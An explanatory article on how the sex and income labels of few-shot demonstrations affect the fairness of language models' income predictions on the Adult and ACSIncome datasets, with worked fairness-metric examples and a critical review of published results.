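# How the Demographic Mix of Few-Shot Examples Affects the Fairness of Language Models' Income Predictions

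## Predicting income from a prompt and measuring the gap between groups

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. In-context learning adapts the model to a task by putting a handful of solved examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt. The model's parameters (the numbers set during training) do not change. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task and the case to decide, with no demonstrations.

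Few-shot prompting works on tables as well as on prose. A researcher writes one row of a census table as a sentence, puts eight other people and their incomes before it, and asks the model whether the ninth person earns more than $50,000 a year. Repeating this for several hundred women and men shows whether the model picks out high earners as often, or as accurately, in one group as in the other. In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, Hu, Liu and Du (2024) examined whether the choice of examples changes the gap between the sexes, such as when the prompt contains only women rather than equal numbers of women and men. The answer depends on the dataset, the way the researchers write the prompt, and which of several measures of the gap they report.

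In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) say that income predictions inform decisions about creditworthiness, insurance premiums and the design of welfare programmes. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), a statistics paper on fair classification, adds that public spending on food, health care, job training and housing relies on good estimates of income. But hardly anyone needs a model to guess whether a particular person earns more than $50,000, and researchers mostly use the task as a stand-in for other decisions. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) use it to represent credit scoring because, they say, banks use similar procedures. In a worked example from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a hypothetical company chooses whom to target with a premium credit card. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*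 (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, calls the task "contrived" and its social utility limited.

Fairness papers count "high income" as the favourable answer. This makes sense when the prediction stands in for a lending decision, because a woman with a high income loses out if the model predicts a low one. But when it stands in for a decision about benefits, a poor applicant may lose help she needs if the model predicts that her income is high.

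### The Adult dataset

Most of the experiments use one dataset, known as Adult or Census Income. Barry Becker extracted it from US government data for 1994, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. According to the repository's page, *Adult* (1996), the dataset has 48,842 records with 14 features each, including age, education, occupation, marital status, sex and weekly working hours. It includes only people over 16 who reported some working hours and an income above $100.

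*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the government also uses to estimate unemployment. The "Census database" mentioned on the page is therefore not a full census. The paper also found more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset. More recently, a later revision of *Few-Shot Fairness* used it to test Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

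Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so women make up 33.1% of the records. This is the only sense in which women are the "minority group" in this literature: the term means the group with fewer records in the table. A copy of the notes that came with the data, the *uci census codebook*, puts the share of high earners among all records at 23.93%. The rate differs sharply by sex. In the portion of the data set aside for training, which has 32,561 records, *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* reports these counts:

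| | Records | Income above $50,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,771 | 1,179 | 10.9% |
| Men | 21,790 | 6,662 | 30.6% |

High-earning women make up only 3.6% of the file. Eight demonstrations drawn from it at random would include no high-earning women about three times in four. A model could also label every woman a low earner and still be correct for 89% of them.

That second oddity comes from where the income threshold is set. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. According to Ding and colleagues, $50,000 marked the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women. An ordinary logistic regression trained on Adult reaches 85% accuracy overall but 92.7% on women, which is unusual because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with actual dollar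 incomes, then varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Both the models' accuracy and the size of the gaps changed considerably, so fairness results on Adult depend partly on the choice of $50,000. Forcing a model to select both groups equally often reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high thresholds, there were so few high earners that some gaps were too uncertain to compare one remedy with another.

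The incomes in Adult are also self-reported, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that people tend to under-report them in household surveys. Values are missing from 3,620 records. Le Quy and colleagues point out that many researchers delete those records, which leaves 45,222, while others keep them or do not explain what they did. As a result, two papers that use Adult may not cover exactly the same people.

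Ding and colleagues proposed replacing Adult with newer census data. Their ACSIncome task uses the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million households a year and is legally mandatory. The nationwide version for 2018 has 1,664,500 records. It keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult directly, though the accompanying software offers other thresholds. Inflation has made $50,000 a less extreme threshold, so giving everyone the more common answer is right for 63.1% of people, compared with about 76% on Adult. Researchers can also use the records of a single state, and the gaps between groups vary greatly from state to state. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used only New York's 2018 records, alongside Adult. Much of the work with language models still uses Adult. CDEI gives the usual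 reason, that a well-known dataset lets researchers compare their findings with published ones.

### From a table row to a prompt

A language model reads text, so the row must first be converted to text. Cherepanova and colleagues replace any numeric code with its meaning (a 1 in the sex column becomes "male"), then join the column names and entries together. Hu and colleagues write the row as a series of short clauses. They leave out race, native country, a survey weight and a column that repeats education as a number, and keep ten features. They also spell out the label ">50K" as "greater than 50K", which reads more naturally in a sentence.

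The prompt then has three parts, in this order: the task description, the demonstrations and the query, meaning the person whose income the model is to predict. Here is a shortened, invented example with two demonstrations:

> Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Reply "greater than 50K" or "less than or equal to 50K".
>
> Example 1: age is 46, education is Masters, occupation is Sales, relationship is Wife, sex is Female, hours per week is 45, income is greater than 50K.
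>
> Example 2: age is 23, education is HS-grad, occupation is Craft-repair, relationship is Own-child, sex is Male, hours per week is 38, income is less than or equal to 50K.
>
> Age is 37, education is Bachelors, occupation is Tech-support, relationship is Wife, sex is Female, hours per week is 40. What is the income?

Without the two examples, this would be a zero-shot prompt. Hu and colleagues usually use eight examples, sometimes four, and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero. For closed models, Cherepanova and colleagues read the answer from the generated text. For open models, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible labels.

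The method varies between papers. Cherepanova and colleagues add a paragraph of advice on the traits high earners tend to have (more education, managerial jobs, a spouse), and Chhikara and colleagues put twelve people into one prompt so that it shows the model the mix of women and men whose incomes it is predicting. These differences make it risky to compare numbers between papers, even on the same dataset.

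Leaving sex out of the prompt, an approach fairness researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does not reliably hide it on Adult, because other columns are correlated with it. The relationship column takes the values Husband, Wife, Own-child, Not-in-family, Other-relative and Unmarried. Without "sex is Female", the query above would still reveal the person's sex through "relationship is Wife". This column reveals the sex of married people but not of single ones. Other columns give weaker hints. For example, Le Quy and colleagues found that men outnumber women about seven to one among people who work more than 40 hours a week, compared with two to one in the whole dataset. Removing every feature that correlates with sex would also remove much of the useful information about income.

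Two numbers describe the make-up of the demonstrations.

- Group share = demonstrations from the minority group ÷ all demonstrations
- Label share = demonstrations labelled high income ÷ all demonstrations

The group share and the label share both run from 0 to 1. With eight demonstrations, a group share of 0.5 means that four are women. A balanced prompt has both shares at 0.5. A minority-only prompt has a group share of 1, meaning all eight are women, but its label share can still vary. It is 0.5 if four of the women earn above the income threshold, 1 if all of them do, and 0 if none do.

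The two shares do not fully determine a prompt's mix of examples. A prompt with four high-earning men and four low-earning women also has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, but sex would perfectly predict income in it. Hu and colleagues prevent this by taking a quarter of the demonstrations from each of the four combinations of sex and income, so a balanced prompt of eight contains two of each.

Hu and colleagues use their label variable, r_y, inconsistently. Their formula counts low-income demonstrations, but their list of prompting strategies uses r_y = 1 for a prompt in which every woman is a high earner, so a reader who relies on the formula will get that strategy backwards. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines its version as the share with the favourable label, which is high income on Adult, so it matches the definition above.

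### Measuring the gap

Every measure in this literature starts from three rates, which one works out separately for women (w) and men (m):

- S, the selection rate: the fraction of the whole group that the model predicts to be high earners
- T, the true positive rate: the same fraction among people who really are high earners
- F, the false positive rate: the same fraction among people who really are low earners

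The measures then compare the rates between the groups, either by subtraction or by division. Vertical bars mean that the sign does not matter.

- Demographic parity gap (also statistical parity difference) = |S(w) − S(m)|. Ratio: the smaller S divided by the larger.
- Equal opportunity gap = |T(w) − T(m)|. Ratio: the smaller T divided by the larger.
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of |T(w) − T(m)| and |F(w) − F(m)|. Ratio: the lower of the T ratio and the F ratio.
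- Average odds gap = ½ × (|T(w) − T(m)| + |F(w) − F(m)|). Papers report it as a difference; the matching ratio would be the mean of the T ratio and the F ratio.

Equal treatment means a gap of 0 or a ratio of 1. The same gap can give very different ratios. Selection rates of 2% and 4% differ by 0.02 and have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 50% and 52% also differ by 0.02 but have a ratio of 0.96. Ratios of false positive rates are especially unstable because false positives are often few, and Hu and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator in case there are none. Besse and colleagues call the demographic parity ratio "disparate impact" and trace it to the four-fifths rule, which California's Fair Employment Practice Commission adopted in 1971. That rule is why 0.8 is so often the pass mark.

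Unlike the other three measures, demographic parity ignores people's actual incomes. Cherepanova and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since they can compute it for people whose incomes they do not know. Le Quy and colleagues regard the same property as its main drawback. On a random sample of Adult, a model that predicted every income correctly would still show a demographic parity gap of about 0.20, because a larger share of men than women are high earners. The other three measures compare high earners with high earners and low earners with low earners, so a perfect model would score 0 on all of them.

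Suppose a model has made predictions for 50 women and 50 men, with these invented results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual high earners | 10 | 20 |
| ...whom the model predicts to be high earners | 7 | 16 |
| Actual low earners | 40 | 30 |
| ...whom the model predicts to be high earners | 4 | 9 |

The model picks 11 of the 50 women and 25 of the 50 men, so the selection rates are 0.22 and 0.50. The true positive rates are 7/10 = 0.70 and 16/20 = 0.80. The false positive rates are 4/40 = 0.10 and 9/30 = 0.30. Putting these into the formulas gives:

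| Measure | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Equalized odds | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Average odds | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The same set of predictions gives a gap of anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the measure. Ratios rank the measures in a different order. Demographic parity has the widest gap, but equalized odds has the worst ratio, because a low-earning man is three times as likely as a low-earning woman to get the favourable answer by mistake. Accuracy is higher for women, at 86% against 74% for men.

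The abbreviation "EOD" is ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it for the equal opportunity difference, which is 0.10 in this example. Elsewhere it stands for the equalized odds difference, which Hu and colleagues write as a delta with the subscript "eo", and which is 0.20 here. A reader who confused the two could conclude that a remedy had halved the gap when nothing had changed. Le Quy and colleagues use another version of equalized odds that adds the two differences instead of taking the larger. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.30 in this example.

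A gap can narrow even when the predictions get worse. If the same model switches its prediction for six of the low-earning women from low earner to high earner, and every other prediction stays the same, it now picks 17 women and the demographic parity gap falls from 0.28 to 0.16. The equalized odds gap halves to 0.10 and the average odds gap halves to 0.075. The equal opportunity gap stays at 0.10 because the predictions for high-earning women haven't changed. All six new predictions are wrong, so overall accuracy drops from 80% to 74%.

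## The case for filling the prompt with minority-group examples

Eight demonstrations drawn at random from Adult will usually include two or three low-earning women and no high-earning ones. Hu and Du (2024) proposed deliberately favouring the smaller group in *Prioritizing minority samples in demonstrations*, a short paper for the machine learning conference ICLR. With Liu, they developed the idea into a longer paper, presented that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

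Supporters of this approach argue that including more examples from the minority group in the prompt narrows the gap between the groups while reducing accuracy little or not at all. On the Adult dataset, the most direct way to apply it is to show the model eight examples of women and none of men.

### Why the choice of examples could matter

A language model's training text contains a great deal about who earns what. Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* that the examples in a prompt can make an existing bias worse. If the examples repeat a pattern the model learned in training, such as high earners being men, they may reinforce it. Cleaning the training text would not fully solve the problem, because biased examples could bring the pattern back.

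Bhaila and colleagues also explain why an ordinary method of choosing examples might favour the majority group. When the favourable outcome is more common in that group, as high income is among men in the Adult dataset, a model can gain accuracy by associating the two. A method designed to find the most useful examples may then select ones that strengthen this association.

Changing the examples is also more practical than retraining. Bhaila and colleagues point out that retraining a large model on cleaner data is often too expensive, and a customer who rents a closed model cannot retrain it from scratch anyway. The customer can still choose what goes into the prompt. Replacing four men with four women takes no extra computing and no access to the model's parameters, so even a small improvement in fairness would be worth having if it were reliable.

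### Three prompts

Hu and colleagues compared a zero-shot prompt with three kinds of few-shot prompt, each with eight demonstrations. The table shows who appears in the demonstrations. The top row gives the average make-up of a random draw, calculated from the counts in Adult's training set.

| Prompt | High-earning women | Low-earning women | High-earning men | Low-earning men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
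| Random draw (average) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minority-only, label share 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority-only, label share 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced prompt and the minority-only prompt with a label share of 0.5 both contain four high earners and four low earners. They differ only in group share, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing the men with women. The two minority-only prompts both contain eight women, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the labels. Comparing the balanced prompt directly with the prompt of eight high-earning women would mix the two changes, and only the balanced prompt would show both possible answers, since the other shows only "greater than 50K".

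This is a better design than adding women to a random draw. A random draw from Adult with more women would usually have a smaller share of high earners too, so a researcher could mistake the effect of fewer high earners for the effect of more women.

The three prompts have become standard baselines. Li and colleagues included them all in their 2026 comparison of fairness methods, calling them "balanced", "minority-balanced" and "minority-unbalanced".

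Hu and colleagues tested each prompt on 512 people and repeated the experiment with five random draws. Because the temperature was zero, differences between runs would come mostly from which people were drawn. The researchers also tested GPT-4-turbo on predicting whether borrowers would default on a payment, where the favourable prediction is no default.

### How to read the scores

The 512 people were not a random sample of Adult. According to Li and colleagues, this line of work typically uses a balanced test set, with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. For 512 people, that means 128 each of high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men.

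A model that labels everyone a low earner is right about 76% of the time on the full Adult dataset, but only 50% of the time on a balanced test set. An accuracy of 73% on the balanced set is therefore well above what a constant answer would achieve, even though it looks low next to the 85% that logistic regression reaches on ordinary Adult data.

The demographic parity gap also has a different meaning here, because any gap must come from mistakes that favour one sex over the other. A model that made no mistakes would pick out 128 women and 128 men as high earners, and the gap would be zero. Suppose instead that the model misses 54 high-earning women and wrongly picks 26 low-earning ones, and so selects 100 women. Among the men, it misses 26 high earners and wrongly picks 55 low earners, and so selects 157. These invented figures give a gap of 57 people out of 256, or 0.223, and an accuracy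 of 0.686. Both match GPT-3.5-turbo's zero-shot results, though its actual mistakes may have followed a different pattern.

The same point can be put in terms of the true positive rate (T) and the false positive rate (F). Because half the people of each sex are high earners, the selection rate for each sex is simply the average of the two:

S = ½ × (T + F)

The demographic parity gap is then

½ × |(T(w) − T(m)) + (F(w) − F(m))|

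On a balanced test set, the demographic parity gap equals the average odds gap if the true and false positive rates are both higher for the same sex. If one rate is higher for women and the other for men, the differences partly cancel and the demographic parity gap is smaller than the average odds gap. It is never larger than the equalized odds gap, so a demographic parity gap of 0.223 means an equalized odds gap of at least 0.223, and the model makes different kinds of mistakes about women and men.

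### The results for GPT-3.5-turbo

The results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, support this view most clearly. The last two columns below convert the average scores on Adult into counts of people, rounded to the nearest whole number and assuming an exactly balanced test set.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Mistakes among 512 people | Difference between numbers of women and men selected |
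|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.223 | 161 | 57 |
| Balanced | 0.731 | 0.169 | 138 | 43 |
| Minority-only, label share 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.158 | 137 | 40 |

Of the three prompts tried on this model, the minority-only prompt had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, it cut the gap by 29% and raised accuracy by almost five percentage points.

Most of the improvement, however, came from adding any demonstrations at all. Going from no demonstrations to a balanced set reduced the gap by 0.054 and raised accuracy by 0.045. Replacing the four men with women reduced the gap by another 0.011 and raised accuracy by 0.002. That replacement accounts for about a sixth of the total reduction in the gap and almost none of the gain in accuracy.

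In a test of 512 people, a difference of 0.011 is about three predictions. If the model selected men more often than women, it could produce this difference by labelling three more women, or three fewer men, as high earners. The difference in accuracy is one prediction. These are averages over five draws, so they are somewhat steadier than a single run, but we would need the standard errors to tell whether a change this small is more than chance.

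Even a small effect could be worth having. If a lender scored a million applicants, half of them women, reducing the gap by 0.011 would be equivalent to about 5,500 more women receiving the favourable answer. The change also went in the direction Hu and colleagues expected, and accuracy did not fall. But the comparison cannot support the idea that filling the prompt with women produced the whole 29% reduction.

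### What the balanced prompt already does

A defender of the view could reply that the balanced prompt also favours the minority group. Women make up a third of Adult but half of this prompt. The increase is much greater for high-earning women, who are 3.6% of the training records and 25% of the balanced demonstrations. In their abstract, Hu and colleagues recommend "deliberately including" minority samples, which need not mean excluding everyone else. On this reading, some of the large improvement from zero-shot to balanced prompts also supports their view.

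The reply is reasonable, but the results for these prompts can't show how much of the improvement came from including women. A balanced set of demonstrations also shows the model how the task pairs a description with an answer, that both answers are possible, and that half of the examples are high earners. Any of these, or the two high-earning women in the set, might change its predictions.

A useful comparison would be a prompt with eight men, four of them high earners. If that prompt narrowed the gap as much as the balanced one did, the women in the balanced prompt would not be the reason. The case for including women would be much stronger if the gap stayed near 0.223. A more practical comparison would use eight randomly drawn people, to test whether deliberate selection beats what a user would get without thinking about fairness. Li and colleagues include random demonstrations among their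 baselines for this sort of comparison.

If including some women produces most of the benefit, a balanced prompt is enough, and it has the advantage of still including men. The argument for a minority-only prompt depends on fairness improving further when the number of women rises from four to eight, and there is little evidence of this from GPT-3.5-turbo.

### The Claude 3 models

Hu and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Like GPT-3.5-turbo, both models are now several generations old. The Claude results are mainly useful for showing whether the same change to a prompt has the same effect on different models.

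With Claude 3 Haiku, the gap narrowed, as the view predicts, but accuracy fell. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much accuracy a user will give up and on who bears the extra mistakes. In the earlier example of 50 women and 50 men, the gap narrowed only because the model made new mistakes. Haiku's accuracy fell because it made more new mistakes than it corrected, so corrections alone cannot explain its narrower gap.

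The results for Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to fit with this view. The model was fairest with no demonstrations, and among its few-shot prompts, the one with equal numbers of women and men was fairer than the one filled with women. Adding demonstrations made it less fair, whereas in GPT-3.5-turbo adding them improved fairness and was the larger effect.

Sonnet may have had less bias for the examples to correct, which left them more room to do harm. If so, minority examples would help most with models that start with a wide gap. That claim is narrower than the original but still useful, and testing it would take many more models. In the meantime, a user would have to measure a particular model's gap before deciding whether to add examples, and then compare a balanced prompt with a minority-only one.

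### "Without sacrificing predictive accuracy"

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues write that including minority samples "significantly boosts fairness without sacrificing predictive accuracy". In the next sentence they say that the proportion of minority to majority samples "affects the trade-off between fairness and prediction accuracy". The two statements seem to conflict, since a trade-off normally means giving up some of one to get more of the other.

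The claim of no sacrifice is compatible with a trade-off between accuracy and fairness if the two refer to different comparisons. For example, if adding demonstrations raises a model's accuracy by five points, and changing the group share then narrows the gap but lowers accuracy by two points, the final prompt is still three points more accurate than zero-shot. The user has sacrificed no accuracy relative to zero-shot, but there is a trade-off between the few-shot prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo did not face even that trade-off, because both accuracy and fairness were slightly better with its minority-only prompt than with its balanced one. The claim of no sacrifice therefore describes GPT-3.5-turbo well, but not Claude 3 Haiku.

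Bhaila and colleagues treat the more cautious statement as the main finding. They summarise the paper as showing that more minority examples and underrepresented labels improve fairness "at some cost to utility", where utility means how well the model predicts. The first of the abstract's two sentences, read alone, would give a different impression.

Hu and colleagues also swapped the labels and sexes in the demonstrations to see which affected the predictions, and they built a search algorithm to find good individual examples. When the algorithm chose the examples, prompts that favoured the minority group still gave the best results. This further supports their view, although the algorithm also selects for how well each example works, which a user who picks eight women at random does not do.

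## The case that labels and similarity matter more than group share

Replacing the four men in a balanced prompt with women moved GPT-3.5-turbo's demographic parity gap by only 0.011. Other researchers have produced much larger changes by altering what the demonstrations show about income, regardless of the number of women. Their results support the view that predictions follow the labels in the prompt, especially the labels of people who resemble the person whose income is being predicted. If that is right, eight women in the prompt will raise women's selection rate only if enough of them are high earners and enough are similar to the women in the test set.

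The view comes from three 2023 papers, whose results don't all agree. The papers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, in one case, GPT-4.

### Prompts with only one group

Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo four examples at a time and compared eight ways of choosing or presenting them. They used four datasets other than Adult to predict American students' reading level (PISA), reoffending by defendants in a Florida county (COMPAS), credit risk (German Credit) and heart disease. They compared Black with white defendants in COMPAS, and the two sexes in the other datasets.

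Three of the eight prompts test group share directly. One is a balanced prompt. Each of the other two takes all four examples from a single group, two with each label, so half the examples carry each label in all three. The demographic parity gaps were:

| Dataset | Balanced | Only one group | Only the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS | 0.315 | 0.273 | 0.267 |
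| German Credit | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| Heart Disease | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.126 |

Both single-group prompts widened the gap on PISA and narrowed it on COMPAS, where the reduction was almost the same whichever race the examples came from. The German Credit results deserve little weight because the model was right only about half the time. The heart disease results are limited by a test set of only about 90 people. Li, Zhang and Zhang concluded that there was no clear and consistent trend.

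The paper cannot show whether examples balanced by group and label reduce bias compared with using no examples. It has no zero-shot results because the model needed examples to make accurate predictions on these tasks. Cherepanova and colleagues nevertheless describe it as showing that balanced examples do not reduce bias.

The COMPAS results also offer little support for the idea that labels drive the gap. In two further prompts, all the examples from one group had one label and all those from the other group had the opposite label, with the pairing reversed between prompts. If the model had copied the pairing, one prompt should have widened the gap and the other narrowed it, but both narrowed it, to 0.258 and 0.300. Four examples may be too few to teach a model this pattern.

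Another prompt contained two people from one group and copies of them with only the group changed, so each pair had the same label. It had the same group and label shares as the balanced prompt, but its demographic parity gap was smaller on all four datasets and its equal opportunity gap was larger on three. So the choice of people can change the gap even when both shares are fixed, and whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on the measure.

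### Prompts in which men earn more

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested the pairing of sex and income on the Adult dataset with 32 examples instead of four. It varied how much the rate of high earners among the men in the prompt exceeded the rate among the women. The paper calls this difference "base rate parity", a confusing name because a higher value means less equality. The value is 0 when the two rates are equal and 1 when every man in the prompt is a high earner and every woman a low earner.

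High earners were equally common among the women and men in the 200-person test set, so a perfectly accurate model would have shown no gap on either measure below.

| Difference in the prompt | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | GPT-4 accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.720 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
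| 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.785 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.790 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

In the paper's table, the demographic parity gap hardly changed in either model as the difference between men's and women's high-income rates in the examples rose from 0 to 0.5. Nearly all the increase came at the extreme, where sex predicted income perfectly. This finding is narrower than the paper's summary, which is that more unequal examples make predictions less fair. The difference in Adult itself is about 0.20, so a random draw of 32 people would usually fall in the range where the gap barely changed.

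Even with the most unequal prompt, GPT-3.5 had a smaller demographic parity gap (0.12) than with no examples (0.17). The same prompt raised GPT-4's gap from 0.21 to 0.28. Both models were least accurate when the examples were equal, although the test set was equal too.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate labels from group share, because prompts with the same difference between the two rates can differ in how many of their 32 examples are women and how many are high earners.

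A companion experiment kept the rates in the prompt equal and increased the number of examples from 0 to 16 to 32. This time the test set was unequal, with a difference of 0.5 between men's and women's rates of high income. GPT-4's demographic parity gap fell from 0.71 to 0.38 and then 0.30, while its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78% and then 75%. A perfect model would have had a gap of 0.5 on this test set, so gaps of 0.38 and 0.30 are too small to match people's real incomes. The equalized odds gap, which is the better guide here, fell from 0.95 to 0.27 and then 0.13, so the examples did make the model's errors more equal between the sexes.

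### Flipping the labels

Changing the labels had the largest effect. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) drew 50 random examples from Adult for each test person and put them in the prompt. They then repeated the experiment with every label reversed, so that high earners appeared as low earners and vice versa. They ran each version five times on GPT-3.5-turbo.

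| Prompt | Selection rate, women / men | True positive rate, women / men | Accuracy, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.065 / 0.464 | 0.357 / 0.840 | 0.898 / 0.742 |
| 50 examples | 0.082 / 0.339 | 0.429 / 0.700 | 0.899 / 0.781 |
| 50 examples, labels flipped | 0.396 / 0.545 | 0.800 / 0.763 | 0.682 / 0.614 |

With correct labels, the examples cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.483 to 0.271. Deleting the sex column from a zero-shot prompt reduced it almost as much, to 0.273. With flipped labels, the gap was 0.037 and favoured women instead of men.

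Flipping the labels would be hard to recommend as a remedy. The reported rates imply that about 130 of every 1,000 women in the test set were high earners. With no examples, the model labelled 65 women per 1,000 as high earners, and about 46 of them were. With flipped labels, it labelled 396 as high earners, and about 104 of them were. It found more than twice as many of the high-earning women, but it also mislabelled 292 low-earning women, about a third of the total. The result was worse still on COMPAS, where accuracy fell from about 66% for both groups to 48% for African American defendants and 41% for everyone else, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

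The experiment is still useful as evidence about what affects predictions. Flipping the labels keeps the same people in the prompt, so the group share stays at about a third while the label share changes a great deal. Among 50 random people from Adult, about 12 are high earners, but about 38 appear to be after flipping. The change is larger for women. The apparent rate of high income rises from 11% to 89% among the women in the prompt, and from 31% to 69% among the men.

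Flipping the labels also reverses every other pattern in the examples, so education, long hours and managerial jobs seem to go with low income. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the larger label share from that of the false patterns in work and education. Earlier studies of ordinary language tasks found that wrong labels sometimes made little difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels matter more here because training data contains few tables.

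They also take the result as further evidence of a bias the model learned from its training text. The results give this some support. In the flipped examples, women were high earners more often than men, yet the model still selected men more often (54.5%, against 39.6% for women). A model that relied on the prompt alone should have favoured women. But the experiment covers only one model and one style of prompt, as they acknowledge.

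The term "label flipping" has since gained a second meaning. In their 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues use it to mean changing the labels of only selected examples, such as by presenting some low-earning women as high earners.

### Similar people and separate label shares

A user who wants more women to receive the favourable answer doesn't have to put false incomes in the prompt. The version of Cherepanova and colleagues' paper presented in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, describes a method that controls the labels by choosing which people to show. It works as follows:

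1. Ask the model to predict the income of everyone in a pool of possible examples, with no demonstrations. Keep its answers as labels. The method assumes that the user doesn't know these people's real incomes.
2. For each test person, look in the pool for the people of the same sex whose features are most similar.
3. Choose a label share for women and another for men. Fill each woman's prompt with similar women in the first proportion, and each man's prompt with similar men in the second.
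4. Repeat this with other label shares and compare the results.

Similarity here means the Jaccard index, the number of feature values two people share divided by the number of distinct values they have between them. If two people match on eight of ten features, they share eight values and have 12 distinct values between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

The researchers tried label shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for each sex, giving 36 combinations. With a share of 0.9 for women and 0.3 for men, for example, most of the examples in a woman's prompt would be similar women whom the model had already labelled high earners, while most of those in a man's prompt would be similar men whom it had labelled low earners.

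On Adult, raising the label share for women steadily raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, selected them. At the highest shares it selected women more often than men. The preprint reports the same relationship on every dataset and model the researchers tried: more high-income examples for one sex meant a higher selection rate for that sex. (For the two datasets that do not concern income, the equivalent is the favourable label.)

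The trend disappeared when the researchers replaced the similar people with randomly chosen ones and kept the label shares about the same. The demographic parity ratio was also lower and varied more between runs. This is the best evidence that similarity matters. A prompt with many high earners can still have no steady effect if they are unlike the person whose income the model is predicting.

This result is compatible with the large effect of random examples in the flipping experiment, because the two experiments made different changes. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 50 examples in which the usual signs of a high income were paired with low-income labels. In the Llama experiment, the random examples were labeled with the model's own guesses, so adding high earners repeated what the model already predicted about people with good jobs and long hours and gave it little information about,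 for example, a part-time shop assistant.

### How much fairness improved

For each model, the researchers reported a combination that reached a parity ratio of at least 0.9. These are the results for the two income datasets, with the zero-shot figure first in each cell:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Mistral 7B | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
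| Adult, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.81 |
| Adult, Llama 3 8B | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| ACSIncome, Mistral 7B | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
| ACSIncome, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.76 |
| ACSIncome, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 0.91 |

Mistral 7B on Adult is the most impressive case. The model went from selecting women about a third as often as men to selecting them almost equally often, and lost three points of accuracy. Its equalized odds ratio also improved, meaning that its error rates for men and women became more similar.

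Llama 3 8B shows the risk of aiming at demographic parity alone. Its errors were already fairly even between the sexes, with an equalized odds ratio of 0.90. The new examples brought the selection rates closer together but made the errors less even, lowering the ratio to 0.77. On ACSIncome, the equalized odds ratio fell for all three models.

The two measures can diverge because high earners are less common among the women in Adult than among the men. A model that predicted every income correctly would therefore have a parity ratio of about 0.36, which is also where Mistral 7B started. Any method that brings the ratio close to 1 must label some people incorrectly, and whether this makes the errors more even or less even between women and men depends on the errors the model was already making.

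Prompts without examples can also reach these parity ratios. In the same paper, a language model wrote and revised one-sentence fairness instructions to use in place of examples. On Adult, the best instruction gave parity ratios of 0.94 for Llama 3 8B and 0.95 for Mixtral 8x7B, with slightly higher accuracy than the examples gave. The ratio for Mistral 7B was only 0.55.

### What this implies about group share

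In all 36 combinations, every example in a prompt was the same sex as the test person. The group share was therefore always 1 for a female test person and 0 for a male one. Because neither value changed between combinations, the group share can't explain why the selection rates did, but the label share can.

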